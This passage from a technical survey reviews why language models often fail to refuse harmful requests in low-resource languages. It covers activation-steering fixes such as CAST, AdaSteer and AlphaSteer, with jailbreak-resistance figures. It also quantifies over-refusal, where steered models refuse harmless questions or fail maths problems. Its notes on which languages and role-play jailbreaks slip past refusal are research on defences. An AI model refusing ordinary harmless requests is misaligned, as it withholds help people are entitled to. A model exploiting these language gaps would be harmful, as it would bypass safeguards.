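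| Low-resource language | 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 |

In the low-resource language, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9. But no request reaches the model's threshold of 5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift that lowers every harmful request's score below the threshold can leave it almost unchanged.

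Aziz and colleagues found such a shift in all three of their models, with lower average scores for harmful requests in low-resource languages. The shift would explain why steering restored many refusals in those languages but had to be stronger. These results are good evidence that the signal was present but too weak, at least for the requests that the models refused once steered.

Steering did not fix every failure to refuse. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations to determine when to add the direction, then sorted the remaining failures in the six low-resource languages by whether the classifier had labelled the request harmful. In Gemma, it had wrongly labelled 93.7% of these requests harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 67.8% of them harmful, but the model still did not refuse after the direction was added. Llama's failures were split evenly between the two types.

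Amharic in Qwen is the extreme case. The classifier recognised 83.6% of the harmful requests, but 52.1% of all harmful requests were recognised and steered yet still not refused. Some step after the detection of harm may be failing, or the model may be unable to write a coherent refusal in Amharic. The judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

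The title *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* overstates the paper's conclusion. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete lack of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures, but they allow that some languages may still need new representations.

### Whether the findings conflict

A retained component below 10% and an AUC above 0.85 can both be correct, because AUC depends on the gap between the two averages relative to the spread of the scores. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the averages lie *g* standard deviations apart, then

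AUC = Φ(*g*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. An AUC of 0.85 requires a gap of about 1.47 standard deviations.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a gap of 5.01 standard deviations between harmful and harmless requests in GPT-OSS. If scores in another language varied as much as in English, keeping 10% of a gap of 5 would give an AUC of only 0.64, and Swahili's 27% would give 0.83. A language that kept 10% could still reach 0.85 if its scores varied about a third as much as in English, so a small retained component does not rule out good separation.

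A negative component means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones, which under these assumptions puts the AUC below 0.5. The AUC could exceed 0.85 only if a few extreme scores distorted the averages. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic and Swahili. The retained component is negative for the literal translations in three of these four combinations, but Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance in all four. The studies must therefore have measured different things.

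| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Machine translations of PolyRefuse | Corrected and localised versions of Do-Not-Answer |
| Harmless prompts | The same Alpaca tasks in every language | A different collection for English than for the other languages |
| Source of the direction | Ten high-resource languages | English |
| Layer | 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen | 16 in both |
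| Token | Final token | Final input token |

The token position is nominally the same, so it probably does not explain the disagreement. The layer may matter in Llama, where Wang and colleagues found that directions from different languages were most alike near layer 12. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers. But in Qwen, layer 16 is next to the layer that Aziz and colleagues used, and both Qwen components are negative for the literal translations.

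The harmless prompts are the most likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a corpus of parallel sentences, and those in the other languages from versions of Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. The subtraction therefore picks up differences between the collections as well as differences between harmful and harmless content.

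An example with three-number activations shows how much the choice of harmless requests can matter. Suppose the English difference **d** is (3, 4, 0). In another language, harmful requests average (2.5, 2, 2) and direct translations of the harmless English requests average (1, 0, 2). The difference is (1.5, 2, 0), and the retained component is 50%. If the harmless requests are replaced with sentences from an unrelated source that average (3, 2, 5), the difference becomes (−0.5, 0, −3) and the retained component becomes −6%, although the model processes the harmful requests exactly as before.

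The same flaw weakens the evidence on localisation. The literal and localised differences had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, but both came from subtracting the same safe average. If that average lies far from both sets of harmful prompts, the two differences will be nearly parallel regardless of how the model processes the wording. Repeating the measurement with translations of the English safe prompts would be a simple way to settle this.

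Tests with parallel prompts, though, can overstate how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Alpaca tasks look nothing like harmful requests, so a model could separate the two sets by recognising a few words. That may be how Llama separates harmful requests in Swahili despite the poor comprehension that Nawal and colleagues found in small models. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that harmfulness representations do degrade in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts are hard to distinguish from harmful ones.

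Aziz and colleagues tested their classifier on harmful requests from outside PolyRefuse, including some written in Indonesia about local religious, ethnic and political matters. It missed 2.4% to 3.3% of the 1,316 region-specific requests. So the signal covers more than translated English requests, but the miss rate doesn't measure how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless requests that look similar.

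Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used better-matched prompts in *Minionese*. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length, such as a request for a letter inciting violence with a request for a letter encouraging peace. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained a separate classifier on the activations for each language in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

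In languages with high to moderately low resources, including Swahili, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests in Swahili, and Aya failed to refuse 95%. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell almost to chance in the late layers. Results on the same prompts therefore suggest an action failure in Swahili and at least a partial representation failure in Yoruba.

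The same study compared the sets of directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in English and in other languages. In the lowest-resource group, these directions were 85 to 90 degrees from the English ones, or almost at right angles, compared with 40 to 65 degrees in the highest-resource group. This helps explain how a classifier trained on Swahili can detect harm that barely registers along an English direction. Ifebi and colleagues classified most failures as mixed, meaning that the harm signal and the refusal signal were both weakened. They found no case in which the harm signal was strong but the model did not refuse.

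Their classifiers may partly detect sentiment, because the harmless twins often replace something bad with something good. They also did not steer the models, so their results can show what information the activations contain but not whether the models use it. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) likewise describes the gap as a routing failure, in which harmful requests in less-resourced languages bypass the parts of the model that produce refusals.

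### Where to look for the harm signal

All these comparisons rely heavily on activations at the end of the prompt, which may be the wrong place to test whether a model represents a request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared that position, which comes after the template markers, with the last token of the user's instruction. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction grouped with those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the prompt grouped with those for harmless requests that the model answered.

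A weak signal at the final token may therefore reflect that the model is about to answer, rather than a failure to detect harm. This makes the high AUC that Aziz and colleagues found at the final token more impressive, because harmful and harmless prompts remained partly distinguishable there even when the model was about to comply.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the directions by appending a question asking whether the user's request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the model's answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although it can make the model refuse the request. Researchers could ask the same question in Yoruba or Twi. A model that answers yes but still fulfils the request has an action failure. A wrong answer could mean that the model did not recognise the harm or that it misunderstood the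 question.

### Sarvam-30B: detecting harm and writing the refusal

*Decided Upstream, Written Late*, by Kompella and Mahajan, gives the most detailed account of an action failure, in the Indian reasoning model Sarvam-30B. In this mixture-of-experts model, most of the 19 layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and send each token through six of them. The study used 100 harmful requests, each matched with a similar harmless one, in English and five Indian languages.

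The first step was to check where the model separates meaning from language. A classifier could identify the language of a request from the activations 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11, and 96% at layer 18, the last layer, compared with 17% by chance. In the middle layers, where language is hardest to identify, harm becomes detectable and the harmfulness directions for the six languages nearly coincide.

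The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, however, where the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of between 22 and 25, compared with 37.4 in English. Aziz and colleagues found a similar weakening in other models. Even in a model designed for these languages, then, harm has a common direction but affects the activations less outside English.

Kompella and Mahajan compared activations from refusals with activations from compliant replies. The difference between them had a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, and it was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. From these results, they conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers, in much the same way in every language, and produces the refusal through a separate change in its late layers.

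The experts involved also overlapped less between languages at layer 18 than at layer 11. Of the ten experts at layer 11 whose use was most closely related to harm in English, five to seven were also among the top ten in each Indian language. At layer 18, at most two were shared. This difference could explain how refusal fails in one language and survives in another, but it is a correlation, and the researchers present it only as a possible mechanism.

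To test whether detection leads to refusal, they added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the model. This made a refusal token about 5.5 times as likely at that layer, but at the output the token was less likely than without steering. It was extremely unlikely there with or without steering, perhaps because a reasoning model rarely begins its response with its decision, so this test alone would be weak evidence.

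Repeating the addition for every token, however, made Sarvam-30B refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Both kinds of request received the same addition, so the difference is strong evidence that the model already distinguished them.

The most likely explanation for the difference between one pass and many is that steering changes the written reasoning. Each token affects the ones after it, so small changes accumulate until the reasoning supports a refusal. Most of that reasoning was in English script even when the user wrote in an Indian language.

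The effect also depended on the layer. In a separate comparison at the same strength, steering restored 87% of refusals at layer 5, 93% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The 80% at layer 10 differs from the main result of 65%, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the decline after layer 10 is clear, and suggests that layers around the middle of the network determine whether the model refuses.

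### The cost of intervening late

Kompella and Mahajan also looked for the parts of Sarvam-30B that produce the refusal by estimating how much each part's output raised or lowered the probability of refusing. In the last layer, the experts raised it strongly and attention lowered it by almost as much. No other layer had much net effect.

They then strengthened or weakened these parts and measured the loss of fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. The unmodified model had a perplexity of about 15.

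| Change | Answered harmful requests that became refusals | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the last attention output | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Reduce it to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 times |
| Double the last layer's expert output | 50% | 2.16 times |
| Triple the output of its shared expert, which processes every token | 0% | 23.7 times |
| Edit eight attention heads | 3% | 1.01 times |
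| Remove four attention heads | 0% | 0.94 times |

Halving the attention output was the best of these changes. It recovered more than half of the missing refusals with little loss of fluency and made the model refuse one of 35 harmless requests. Strengthening the experts had large side effects, and the 50% in the table comes from only six cases with degraded replies. Editing individual attention heads, the separate units of an attention step, had few side effects but did not recover any refusals. That test was weak, however, because most replies ended before the model reached a verdict.

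The measured side effects are only a rough guide for multilingual use. The perplexity test used English Wikipedia text, so it could miss damage to Tamil or Punjabi. The researchers did not measure perplexity for steering at every token, which had the highest recovery rate. They also tested the interventions on different sets of requests. A language model judged the replies, and people did not check them on a large scale.

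Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. It complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages. Late experts, this time at layer 47, again pushed towards refusal, while an attention step at layer 40 pushed against it by the same estimated amount. Weakening that attention step left perplexity unchanged, but they did not report how many refusals it restored. Strengthening the experts raised refusal by at most 24 points, to 59%, and strengthening them further made the text break down.

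The check supports the finding that opposing late components shape refusal in more than one model. It does not test whether refusal builds up during the reply, because Qwen3-30B-A3B answered without written reasoning. The results from both models also don't show what happens in a language such as Twi or Yoruba, where the harm signal itself may be missing.

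## Raising refusal of harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

Adding a refusal direction to every request can restore refusal in a low-resource language, but it also makes the model refuse harmless requests. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by first estimating whether a request is harmful, then deciding whether to steer or how strongly. Its selectivity is limited by the accuracy of that estimate, which tends to be lowest in the languages where refusal most needs restoring.

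### Why steering every request causes false refusals

Adding the same amount to every request's score has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold. It doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so if their scores overlap, refusing more harmful requests means refusing more harmless ones too.

The AUC, which measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of request, determines how steep this trade is. With normally distributed scores of equal spread and averages *g* standard deviations apart, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests will also refuse this share of harmless ones:

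false refusal rate = Φ(1.645 − *g*), where *g* = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

The result is 57% at an AUC of 0.85, 25% at 0.95 and 5% at 0.99. Most languages that Aziz and colleagues tested had an AUC above 0.85, but that can still be far too low for steering every request.

Tests on real models show the same problem. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal direction to every request as a comparison for their own method. They measured how often three models withstood jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. They also measured how many safe questions the models still answered from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, and how many school maths problems they solved from GSM8K.

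| Model | Jailbreaks withstood | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 100% | 92.4% → 4.0% | 81% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 100% | 97.2% → 71.6% | 96% → 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% → 99.4% | 82.0% → 6.0% | 79% → 0% |

A gate steers only the requests that a classifier flags as harmful, but the overlap between harmful and harmless requests remains. If the classifier used the same single score, developers would face the same trade-off between missed harmful requests and false alarms. But a classifier can combine several scores, and developers can set its threshold with examples from the target language. A gate also lets developers choose the steering strength separately from which requests to steer, so they can steer hard enough to produce a clear refusal without pushing every borderline harmless request toward refusal.

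### CAST: one vector to detect, another to steer

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, the best-known gate of this kind. CAST uses a condition vector to identify a type of request, such as harmful requests, and a behaviour vector to make the model refuse.

For the behaviour vector, they combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies. This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs, and they recorded the activations at those openings. For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories, paired each with a random Alpaca task, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each request. For both vectors, they centred the activations and took the first principal component, the axis along which the activations vary most, instead of the difference of means.

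When a new request arrives, CAST projects its activation **h** onto the condition vector **c** and calculates the cosine similarity between **h** and the projection. Since the projection is parallel to **c**, this simplifies to

|**h** · **c**| / (|**h**| |**c**|)

which is the cosine similarity between **h** and **c** without its sign. Harmful requests can therefore have either higher or lower values than harmless ones. (In practice, CAST also passes the projection through a tanh function, which hardly changes small numbers.) A grid search tries different layers, thresholds and both directions of comparison, and keeps the combination with the best F1 score, which balances missed harmful requests against false alarms. In Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model, the search selected layer 7 and a value below 0.048. If a request meets the condition, CAST adds the behaviour vector for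 the rest of the reply.

In English, this raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate on harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, while false refusals rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. However, the harmless test requests came from Alpaca, like those used to train the condition, so the gate was not tested on unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests.

The gate can fail on other kinds of harmless request. When Sheng and colleagues applied CAST to the three models in the table above, the models still answered most safe XSTest questions but solved none of the maths problems. The researchers attribute the maths failures to the gate classifying the problems as malicious.

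Results for CAST also vary widely between studies. Gemma-2-9B with CAST withstood 91% of attempts using AIM, a role-playing jailbreak, in Sheng and colleagues' tests, but 8% in another study of the same model. Differences in how each team trained the condition or chose the steering strength may explain part of this gap. *PatchBench* (2026), which measures the side effects of interventions on activations, isolates the condition's effect by applying the same refusal vector at the same strength with and without the condition.

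### AdaSteer: a different strength for each request

The study with the 8% result introduced a rival method. In AdaSteer, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, replace the on-off decision with a steering strength calculated for each request from two directions:

- The rejection direction is the average activation of harmful requests that the model refused, minus the average of those it answered.
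- The harmfulness direction is the average of harmless requests that the model answered, minus the average of harmful requests that it answered. It points towards the harmless side, despite its name.

AdaSteer measures how far a request lies along each direction, starting from the average of the answered harmful requests. If these positions are *p*ᵣ and *p*ₕ, two fitted lines give the strengths:

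λᵣ = *w*ᵣ*p*ᵣ + *b*ᵣ and λ_c = *w*_c*p*ₕ + *b*_c

To fit the first line, the researchers measured how much steering the model needed before it refused each harmful request it had previously answered. Requests further from the refusing side needed more steering. To fit the second, the researchers measured how much steering in the opposite direction the model needed before it answered each harmless request it had wrongly refused.

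The vector for this opposite push is the harmfulness direction projected onto the rejection direction. Both pushes therefore act along the same line, so the second can cancel part of the first. In effect, AdaSteer adds a single refusal direction to every request, with a strength that depends on two scores.

Across seven types of jailbreak, AdaSteer raised the average share of attacks that the models withstood from 38.1% to 91.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 41.4% to 91.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.3% to 85.9% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama and Gemma also answered a larger share of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, while Qwen's share fell from 95.0% to 91.1%.

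One of the seven attacks consists of harmful requests in other languages. The table gives the share that each model withstood.

| Model | No steering | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 9% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 4% | 86% |

CAST made two of the models less safe on these requests, while AdaSteer appears to have almost solved the problem. The study has no matching harmless requests in those languages, so the effect on false refusals there is unknown.

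*CLEAR* (Koyejo, 2026) also uses graded control. It adjusts the influence of a safety adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, based on the model's activations. This cut the success rate of attacks in the HarmBench test from 32.3% to 0.5% in Llama-3-8B. Because the adapter needs training, the method falls between steering and retraining.

### A gate calibrated in the target language

Aziz and colleagues designed their gate for models that can still distinguish harmful requests in a low-resource language but give them lower scores than in English. It relies on high-resource languages to learn what harm looks like and on a few target-language examples to adjust the classifier. They build it in five steps:

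1. For each of ten high-resource languages, they calculate a difference of means from 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests and scale it to length one.
2. They stack the ten directions in a matrix and calculate its singular vectors, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much of the ten directions each one captures. Ten axes span the harmfulness subspace. Since there were only ten directions to begin with, this keeps all of them.
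3. They project the activation at a request's final token onto the ten axes. This turns a list of several thousand numbers into ten scores, which they then put on a common scale.
4. They fit a logistic regression to these scores. It gives each score a weight and adds them up into a single number *g*, which is higher for requests that look harmful. The training data are the high-resource requests plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in the target language.
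5. They choose the threshold τ with the best F1 score and keep it fixed for testing.

The published description of the last step is not entirely clear. According to the text, the threshold depends on the target-language examples, but the pseudocode selects it on the whole training set, where about 4,000 requests in high-resource languages would outnumber the 64 new ones. Anyone repeating the method should compare both versions.

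The additional axes help a little. Averaged over different numbers of target-language examples, the classifier's F1 score in low-resource languages was 0.776 with one axis and 0.810 with ten.

The gate then steers at one layer, the one where removing the high-resource direction had reduced refusal most. If *g* exceeds τ, it adds the direction with strength λ. Otherwise, it ablates the direction. The strength comes from the scores of high-resource requests along that direction:

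λ = *Q*₇₅(harmful) − *Q*₂₅(harmless)

*Q*₇₅ and *Q*₂₅ are the 75th and 25th percentiles. If they were 8 and 1, λ would be 7. A flagged request that scored 1, the score of a clearly harmless request in a high-resource language, would move to 8, well into the harmful range. The rule therefore compensates for low starting scores without tuning a strength for each language. However, a harmless request flagged by mistake is shifted by the same large amount and will often be refused.

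Ablation is meant to reduce false refusals among requests that the gate classifies as harmless. But if the gate misses a harmful request, ablation can remove a refusal that the unsteered model would have given. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal, 2026) found a related risk in models steered to refuse less, which kept refusing ordinary harmful requests but became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. CAST avoids this particular risk by not steering unflagged requests.

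### Results in six low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues compared the methods in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They tested CAST and AdaSteer first with the original training data, then with the data they used for their own gate. The table shows selectivity averaged over the six languages. The last two columns give refusal rates averaged over languages and models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean selectivity | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
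|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 43.9% | 9.9% |
| Gate, no target-language examples | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| Gate, 32 + 32 examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 67.2% | 12.7% |
| CAST, original data | 19.2 | 62.9 | 10.5 | 30.9 | 60.3% | 29.5% |
| CAST, matched data | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 | 51.9% | 18.3% |
| AdaSteer, original data | 12.0 | 48.0 | 28.1 | 29.4 | 60.9% | 31.5% |
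| AdaSteer, matched data | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 59.6% | 52.8% |

The calibrated gate improved selectivity over the unsteered model in all 18 combinations of model and language. CAST and AdaSteer both raised refusal of harmful requests, but CAST's selectivity, 33.6 points on matched data, was no better on average than the unsteered model's, and AdaSteer's was much worse.

CAST had different problems in Qwen and Llama, which its average does not show. It changed little in Qwen, where refusal of harmful requests in Swahili went from 22.9% to 21.0%. In Llama, it raised refusal of harmful requests in Sinhala from 40.9% to 81.1%, but it also raised refusal of harmless ones from 4.8% to 57.2%.

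AdaSteer's 6.8 points are less informative about the method itself, because it reached 29.4 with its original data. The original harmfulness direction used harmless requests chosen to test for excessive caution, whereas the matched version used ordinary Alpaca tasks. This change may have made AdaSteer poor at detecting when to limit steering. With the matched data, Llama refused between 79% and 92% of harmless requests, depending on the language. Aziz and colleagues also developed their gate on PolyRefuse, the dataset used for the comparison, which may favour the gate over methods designed for English jailbreaks.

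The gate also increases false refusals in some languages. In Qwen, refusal of harmful requests in Yoruba doubled from 43.5% to 87.2%, but refusal of harmless requests also rose, from 39.8% to 48.6%. In Sinhala, false refusals rose from 11.6% to 25.6%. Gemma did better in Yoruba, where refusal of harmful requests rose from 66.6% to 90.4% and false refusals fell from 30.4% to 25.6%. Ablation on unflagged requests probably contributed to that fall.

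Without target-language examples, the gate helped Qwen and Gemma but reduced Llama's mean selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 points. Llama refused fewer harmful requests in all six languages, and in Khmer its refusal rate on them fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. The threshold was set on high-resource languages and was most likely too high for the lower scores in these languages. The classifier then labelled many harmful requests harmless, and ablation removed refusals that Llama would otherwise have given. With 64 examples from each language, selectivity rose to 41.5 points.

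These examples may need to come from the target language. Aziz and colleagues calibrated the classifier in one low-resource language and tested it in another. In Gemma, its average F1 score was 0.908, close to the 0.912 it reached when calibrated and tested in the same language. In Llama, the score was 0.628 compared with 0.804, so the model that most needed calibration gained least from examples in other languages. Faruna's method of clamping an English direction needs no target-language data, but it has no classifier to prevent refusals of harmless requests.

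Collecting 64 examples takes little effort compared with retraining a model, but the examples have to resemble the requests people send. In this experiment, the calibration and test requests came from the same dataset, and the harmless ones were all Alpaca tasks. A threshold set on these could be too low for harmless medical or legal questions. The gate left scores on a multilingual knowledge test almost unchanged and added at most 2.2% to generation time.

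### Finding out which part to fix

When a model with the gate still answers a harmful request, either the classifier missed the request or steering failed to produce a refusal. Classifier misses account for 94% of failures in Gemma, while steering failures account for 68% in Qwen. The next table gives both types of failure as shares of all harmful requests in the six languages.

| Model | Refused | Missed by the classifier and answered | Flagged and steered, but not refused | Estimated refusal with a perfect classifier |
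|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 12.0% | 25.3% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 61% |

The last column assumes that steering would work as often on the missed requests as on those already flagged. In Qwen, the classifier flagged 84.5% of harmful requests and steering succeeded on 59.2% of all harmful requests, which is 70% of those flagged. If so, a classifier that caught every harmful request would leave almost none unrefused in Gemma, but about 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama.

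A separate test supports these estimates. Aziz and colleagues compared the gate with steering every request on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so the results cover only refusal of harmful ones.

| Model | No steering | Gate | Every request steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 68.1% | 71.5% |
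| Gemma-2-9B | 14.9% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2% | 60.4% | 62.4% |

With the gate, the refusal rate on harmful requests was within two to four points of the rate when every prompt was steered. Even a perfect classifier triggering the same steering would therefore not have stopped Qwen and Llama from answering most of the harmful requests they still answered.

Lowering the threshold of Gemma's classifier would catch more harmful requests but also cause more false refusals. The harmful requests that Gemma still answered were on average 0.276 from the threshold, and the harmless ones that it had begun to refuse were 0.353 from it, compared with 1.120 for harmless requests that it still answered. More varied examples, or scores that separate the borderline cases better, could reduce both errors.

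In Qwen, the steering itself needs improvement. The gate used the same strength in all six languages, although Qwen had needed stronger steering to reach peak refusal in lower-resource languages. An obvious next step is to set the strength separately for each language, provided the replies remain coherent. If stronger steering produces only garbled text, the model may need training to write refusals in that language.

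The main cause of failure also varies between languages within a model. In Burmese, 89% of Qwen's remaining failures were classifier errors, compared with 23% in Amharic. Developers would therefore need to improve detection for Burmese and steering for Amharic, even though steering is Qwen's main problem on average.

### AlphaSteer: leaving harmless activations unchanged

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues proposed, has no separate classifier. It learns a matrix **Δ** that calculates a steering vector from each activation:

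**h**′ = **h** + λ**Δh**

Sheng and colleagues choose **Δ** so that **Δh** is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction **r** for harmful ones. The first condition is the null-space constraint. The null space of a set of activations consists of all directions at right angles to every activation in the set. If **Δ** acts only on the part of an activation that lies in the null space of the harmless activations, it adds nothing to the harmless activations at any steering strength.

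Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the second is always 0 for harmless requests, as in (1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 5). The null space is then the second axis. If a typical harmful activation is (4, 4, 2) and **r** is (3, 4, 0), the matrix can multiply the second number by (0.75, 1, 0). The result is the full vector (3, 4, 0) for the harmful activation and zero for both harmless ones.

With enough real harmless activations, there is some variation along every axis, so the exact null space is empty. Sheng and colleagues therefore calculate how strongly harmless activations vary along each axis and treat the axes with the least variation as if they had none. A matrix **P** projects activations onto these axes. They then fit **Δ** = **Δ̃P** by a form of least squares that brings **Δ̃Ph** close to **r** for harmful training requests, with a penalty on large entries to prevent overfitting.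 Harmless activations still move slightly, because they vary a little along the chosen axes.

With AlphaSteer, Llama resisted an average of 91.9% of jailbreaks, Qwen 97.3% and Gemma 98.2%, close to the results of steering every request. Llama still answered 91.2% of safe XSTest questions, compared with 92.4% before steering and 4.0% when the refusal direction was added for every request. The models' GSM8K scores stayed within three points of their unsteered scores.

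The main experiments do not test AlphaSteer on requests in other languages, and its design suggests two possible problems with them. The constraint protects only activations that resemble the harmless examples used to calculate **P**. If those examples are all in English, a harmless Yoruba request might have an activation such as (1, 2, 2), and the matrix in the example would give it half of the refusal vector. Steering also weakens as the harm signal weakens, so a harmful request at (2, 1, 5) would get only a quarter of the refusal vector, although requests with weak signals need more steering. Adding harmless requests from each target language would help with the first problem, but each new language is likely to use more of the axes and leave fewer for steering.

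## Effects on helpfulness, capability and resistance to misuse

Steering a model towards refusal can also change how it treats harmless requests, how well it performs other tasks and how well it withstands attacks. These effects need separate tests, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers have measured them mostly in English, so even careful studies provide little evidence about side effects in Yoruba or Khmer.

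### Refusals of harmless requests

False refusals are most likely for requests that resemble harmful ones. *PatchBench* tests for them with 50 harmful prompts that each model had wrongly answered, plus 29 variations on each prompt written by another model. Nineteen variations keep the harmful intent but change the wording, spelling or punctuation, or translate the prompt into French or Spanish. Five keep the form of the request but give it a harmless purpose, and five use its alarming words in an innocent question. After a precise repair, the model would refuse the original prompt and its harmful variations but answer the ten harmless ones.

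The table compares the three conditional methods (CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer) with steering every request. The small models are Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Llama-4-Scout is a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters.

| Method | Harmful refused, small models | Harmless refused, small models | Harmful refused, Llama-4-Scout | Harmless refused, Llama-4-Scout |
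|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 1.6% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| Every request steered | 90.2% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 5.5% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 19.7% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 16.9% | 73.6% | 15.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 10.3% | 79.7% | 25.2% |

In the small models, AlphaSteer gave the best balance. Steering every request made these models refuse almost half of the harmless variations. In Llama-4-Scout, AlphaSteer caused the most false refusals. Steering every request caused far fewer, and its selectivity of 57 points was slightly better than AlphaSteer's. The ranking of methods in small models may therefore not hold in larger ones.

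Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the averages, refusing 26% of the harmless variations with AlphaSteer, 29% with CAST and 35% with AdaSteer. The methods had been tuned on prompts of the same kinds, including harmless ones, so an untuned method would probably do worse.

The false refusals also had different causes. Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless requests that had the same form as harmful ones, while Gemma with CAST more often refused those containing alarming words. A developer who tests only one kind of harmless request could miss most of the false refusals.

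The exact rates depend on the judge and on which model writes the prompts. In a human check, the judge, WildGuard, missed 11 of 78 refusals and mislabelled 4 of the 124 other replies as refusals, so the highest false refusal rates are probably underestimates. When GPT-4o wrote the variations instead of Mistral Large, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, but CAST's false refusal rate in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29% to 39%.

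*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) measured false refusals in a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, with two public tests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming wording, and OR-Bench-Hard has 1,319 harmless prompts that leading models often refuse. The paper compared ordinary refusal steering with small add-ons that the researchers had trained. Both raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points.

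On XSTest alone, refusal steering raised the false refusal rate from 5% to about 15%. The increase was partly due to the researchers' choice of steering strength, which gave the best defence at a false refusal rate they considered acceptable. On OR-Bench-Hard, the unsteered model already refused 76.4% of prompts, so steering could add at most 23.6 points. Even a modest rise there can eliminate most of the remaining helpful answers.

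### Knowledge, mathematics, coding and tool use

Lowet and Kurzeja also tested whether the interventions made the model less capable. They trained one add-on on each of two sets of documents written by Claude Opus 5. One set shows an AI acting in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The other follows a handbook on careful work that contains no ethics. They then subtracted the handbook add-on from the constitution add-on to cancel what the model had learned only from the style of the documents.

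These add-ons were either low-rank adapters, which change the model's weights slightly, or learned steering vectors, which add a direction whose strength depends on the activation. The table shows the change in score in percentage points, with add-on results averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Unsteered score | Refusal steering | Learned steering vector | Low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
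| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.8% | −0.5 | −2.9 | −4.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.2% | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 45.8% | −1.9 | −7.7 | −20.8 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 78.3% | −0.9 | −13.1 | −14.3 |

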